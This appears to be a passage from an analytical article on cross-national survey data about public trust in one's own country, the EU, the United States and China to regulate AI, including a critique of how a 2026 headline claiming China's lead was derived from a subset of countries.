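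| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Argentina | 33 | 31 | 35 | 39 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |

In 16 of the 25 countries, more than half of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI. Trust was highest in India, where 89% trusted their country and 71% trusted it a lot. No more than 39% trusted their own country a lot anywhere else. At the low end, only 22% of Greeks trusted Greece, fewer than trusted China. Americans were almost evenly split, with 44% trusting the United States and 47% not trusting it. Only 8% trusted it a lot.

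### Are people judging AI regulation or governments in general?

Very few people can know much about how four different governments regulate AI. Respondents might think about AI and what they have heard about its regulation, or simply say how they feel about each government.

People who have a favourable view of a foreign power are more likely to trust it to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* found this link in all 25 countries for China and in all 24 countries outside the United States for the US. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the Turkish figures were 55% and 21%. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it on AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. Pew chose the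 Turkish and Polish figures as examples, so the gaps in a typical country may be smaller.

Trust also differs by party. In March 2025, two months into Donald Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. This 18-point gap is wider than the seven-point party gap in concern about AI in 2026. Poushter and colleagues found that trust in one's own country was also related to party or to support for the governing coalition in many other countries.

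Trust in the United States to regulate AI also divided left and right outside the country, among people who had less reason to follow American AI policy. In Australia, 53% of people on the ideological right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% of those on the left. Republicans may have preferred Trump's approach to AI, but it seems unlikely that so many Australians had compared American AI rules with the alternatives.

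India provides the clearest evidence that people can express trust without having AI in mind. Only 46% of Indian adults said they had heard anything about AI, but 89% trusted India to regulate it, so at least 43% expressed trust without saying they had heard of the technology. Their answers can hardly be based on a view of India's AI policy. Because Pew interviewed Indians face to face, some may also have been reluctant to criticise their government to a stranger.

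Indians and Japanese were also more likely to have no opinion about the EU than about their own country. When Pew asked Indians about India, 6% were not sure or gave no answer, compared with 31% when it asked about the EU. In Japan, 21% were not sure about Japan and 37% were not sure about the EU. People knew just as much about AI in both cases, so the difference must have come from how familiar they were with the government in question.

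Trust also varies with how people feel about AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that in Greece, 51% of those who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who were mainly concerned. Only one Greek in ten was mainly excited, so the 51% is uncertain by about ten points, but the 35-point gap is much larger.

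This link could run in either direction, since people who trust regulators have less reason to worry about AI, and people who like AI may see less that could go wrong with regulating it. Excited people also generally trusted the other governments more. In Greece, 62% of them trusted the EU, compared with 30% of the concerned. In Brazil, 58% of the excited and 30% of the concerned trusted the United States, and in Mexico the figures for China were 56% and 32%. A person who had compared regulators would probably trust some more and others less, so higher trust in all of them looks more like general optimism or a general readiness to trust institutions.

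People's general opinion of a country only partly explains whether they trust it to regulate AI. More than four in ten Turks who liked the United States did not say they trusted it to do so. Turks were also more likely to trust China than the United States (32% against 23%), and China's greater popularity explains only part of that nine-point gap. If every Turk had either a favourable or an unfavourable view of each country, the totals imply that about 24% liked the United States and 32% liked China. If the United States had been as popular as China, about 27% would have trusted it, still five points below China.

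The remaining difference comes mostly from people with an unfavourable view, who were more willing to trust China than the United States. They may have thought China was better able to control its AI companies. Or they may have disliked the United States more strongly, which dividing views into favourable and unfavourable would not show.

People's answers seem to depend mainly on their opinion of each government and somewhat on how they feel about AI. Pew could test this by asking the same people how much they trust each government to regulate something else, such as medicines. If the two sets of answers were nearly identical, the AI question would add little to Pew's usual questions about governments.

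### The EU, the United States and China compared

Trust in the EU was slightly higher in its member states (a median of 54%) than elsewhere (48%). This difference is less reliable than it looks, because the 48% is the midpoint between the two middle countries of the 16 non-members, India (44%) and South Korea (53%).

The nine member states differed much more from one another. Trust in the EU was 71% in Germany and 68% in the Netherlands, but 42% in Italy and 38% in Greece. In Germany, the Netherlands, France, Hungary and Sweden, people trusted the EU and their own country almost equally. Greeks, Italians and Spaniards trusted the EU more than their own country, while Poles trusted their own country more.

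Outside the EU, more than half of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI in countries including Nigeria, Australia, Indonesia, Kenya and Canada. Only 26% did in Brazil and 31% in Argentina, where about a third were unsure rather than distrustful. In 19 countries, people with more education were more likely to trust the EU. In the United Kingdom, for example, 67% of those with a postsecondary education did, compared with 49% of those with less. More educated people may have had a better opinion of the EU in general or known more about it.

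Supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe tended to trust the EU less, and the United States more, to regulate AI than other people did. In Germany, 43% of Alternative for Germany supporters trusted the EU, compared with 78% of other Germans. Pew found that supporters of several such parties, including Reform UK, Vox in Spain and National Rally in France, trusted the United States more than non-supporters did. Someone who wants light regulation might reasonably prefer the American approach to the European one. The pattern could also have nothing to do with views about AI, since these parties are critical of the EU and often closer to Trump than their rivals are.

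In Kenya and Nigeria, trust in the United States and China was equally high. In Nigeria, 79% trusted each of them to regulate AI, but only 46% trusted their own country, so Nigerians were not simply giving a favourable answer about every government.

Trust in China to regulate AI was clearly higher than trust in the United States in four countries: Mexico (38% to 24%), Indonesia (64% to 54%), Turkey (32% to 23%) and South Africa (57% to 50%). China also led by four points in Argentina and one in Italy, but those gaps could be due to chance. Poushter and colleagues note that people in Indonesia and South Africa also had a more favourable overall view of China than of the United States.

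In several other Asian countries, by contrast, people trusted the United States far more than China. The gap was 37 points in both India and South Korea and 34 in Japan, where only 7% trusted China. India has a border dispute with China, and Japan and South Korea are American allies, so people there had reasons unrelated to AI to prefer the United States.

In 19 countries, adults under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust China to regulate AI. In Spain, 54% of the younger group and 21% of the older group trusted it. In some countries older people were more often unsure, which accounts for part of the gap. Young adults were also more likely to trust the United States in ten countries, including Nigeria, where 82% of them did, compared with 65% of older adults.

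The age gap in trust in China to regulate AI resembles the age gap in general opinion of the country. In the Spring 2026 survey, 70% of Mexicans under 35 had a favourable view of China, compared with 44% of those aged 50 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of China by age* (2026). In Brazil the figures were 60% and 39%. Young people may therefore trust China more on AI mainly because they view it more favourably in general.

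Pew's results don't include the views of people in China, but Li (2026) covers them in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, which used parallel surveys in the United States and China. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival government least. Pew's American results are similar, except that Americans trusted the EU about as much as the United States.

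### How the choice of countries moves a median

The EU's median of 53% in 2025 is the figure for South Korea, the middle country of the 25. The next figure below it is 47%, for France. If Pew had not surveyed Nigeria and Germany, where trust in the EU was among the highest, France would have been the middle country and the median would have been 47%. The headline would then have been that less than half of people trust the EU, without any change in people's opinions.

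Leaving out the same two countries would not have changed the other medians, which were 55% for people's own country, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The EU would have gone from nearly level with people's own country to eight points behind it.

Limiting the comparison to countries at one income level has a larger effect. In the nine middle-income countries in the 2025 survey, the United States had the highest median trust of the three, well ahead of the EU.

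| Median % who trust each to regulate AI | China | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 countries, 2025 | 27 | 37 | 53 |
| Nine middle-income countries, 2025 | 39 | 50 | 42 |
| The same nine without India and Nigeria, 2025 | 39 | 35 | 36 |
| Seven middle-income countries, 2026 | 43 | 35 | 34 |

The first three rows come from the same interviews. Without India and Nigeria, median trust in the United States across the middle-income countries falls by 15 points, and China moves from last place to first. Trust in the United States was 50% or more in five of the nine countries, including India and Nigeria, and 35% or less in the other four, so removing those two moves the median into the lower group.

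### Did China take the lead in 2026?

The last row of the table gives the 2026 medians reported by The News International, which appear to show China overtaking both the United States and the EU. CGTN, China's state broadcaster, drew a broader conclusion in its headline, *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI in Pew's latest survey* (2026). According to the summary below the headline, the result comes from 12 countries and regions. The full survey covered 37.

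Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert's 2026 report has a chapter on whether people trust China, the United States or the EU to regulate AI. The News International names five places where China scored higher than the other two: Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Pew added all five to the survey in 2026, along with seven other places, and the total of 12 matches the number CGTN gives. Pew therefore most likely asked the question only where it had not asked it the year before.

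This explanation doesn't fit well with The News International's report that the median covers seven middle-income countries, because ten of the 12 new places are middle-income. The newspaper's median may leave out some of the places, or Pew may have chosen the 12 in some other way.

If the 12 are the new places, they include neither the United States nor any EU member. They also exclude India, Japan and South Korea, where far more people trusted the United States than China in 2025. CGTN's headline would then be true only of a group that leaves out most of the places where China had done worst. Even in the seven middle-income countries, the median share of adults who trusted China was 43%, less than half.

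In 2025, more people already trusted China than the EU or the US to regulate AI in Indonesia, South Africa, Argentina and Mexico, although China's lead over the EU in Mexico was only three percentage points.

An international survey by the research company Public First, described by The Next Web, also gives a less favourable picture of China. It looked at trust in AI models from different countries. People saw China as ahead in AI capability, but it did not come first for trust, and it drew both strong trust and strong distrust. This doesn't contradict Pew's results, because trusting a country's products is different from trusting it to regulate them, but it makes it harder to read CGTN's headline as a sign that the world trusts China most on AI.

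The 2026 results can't show whether trust in China has risen since 2025. If Pew asked the question only in new places, no country has a figure for both years. The median for middle-income countries was four points higher for China in 2026 than in 2025 and 15 points lower for the United States, but leaving India and Nigeria out of the 2025 figures is enough to produce the whole American drop.

Trust in China may have risen, though the evidence is indirect. Fagan told Euronews that favourable views of China had become more common in many middle-income countries over the past year, and The News International's report links this to the results on AI. The link is plausible because people who like China are more likely to trust it on AI. In Pakistan, one of the places where China led, only 15% had a favourable view of the United States, while 83% trusted China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to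 the Indian news site ThePrint.

A rise in China's popularity might have only a modest effect on trust in it to regulate AI. In Turkey in 2025, people with a favourable view of China were 34 percentage points more likely to trust it to regulate AI than people with an unfavourable view. If people who came to like China became as trusting as those who already did, a ten-point rise in its popularity would add about three points to trust. With a sample of about a thousand people, a change that small in one country could easily be due to chance.
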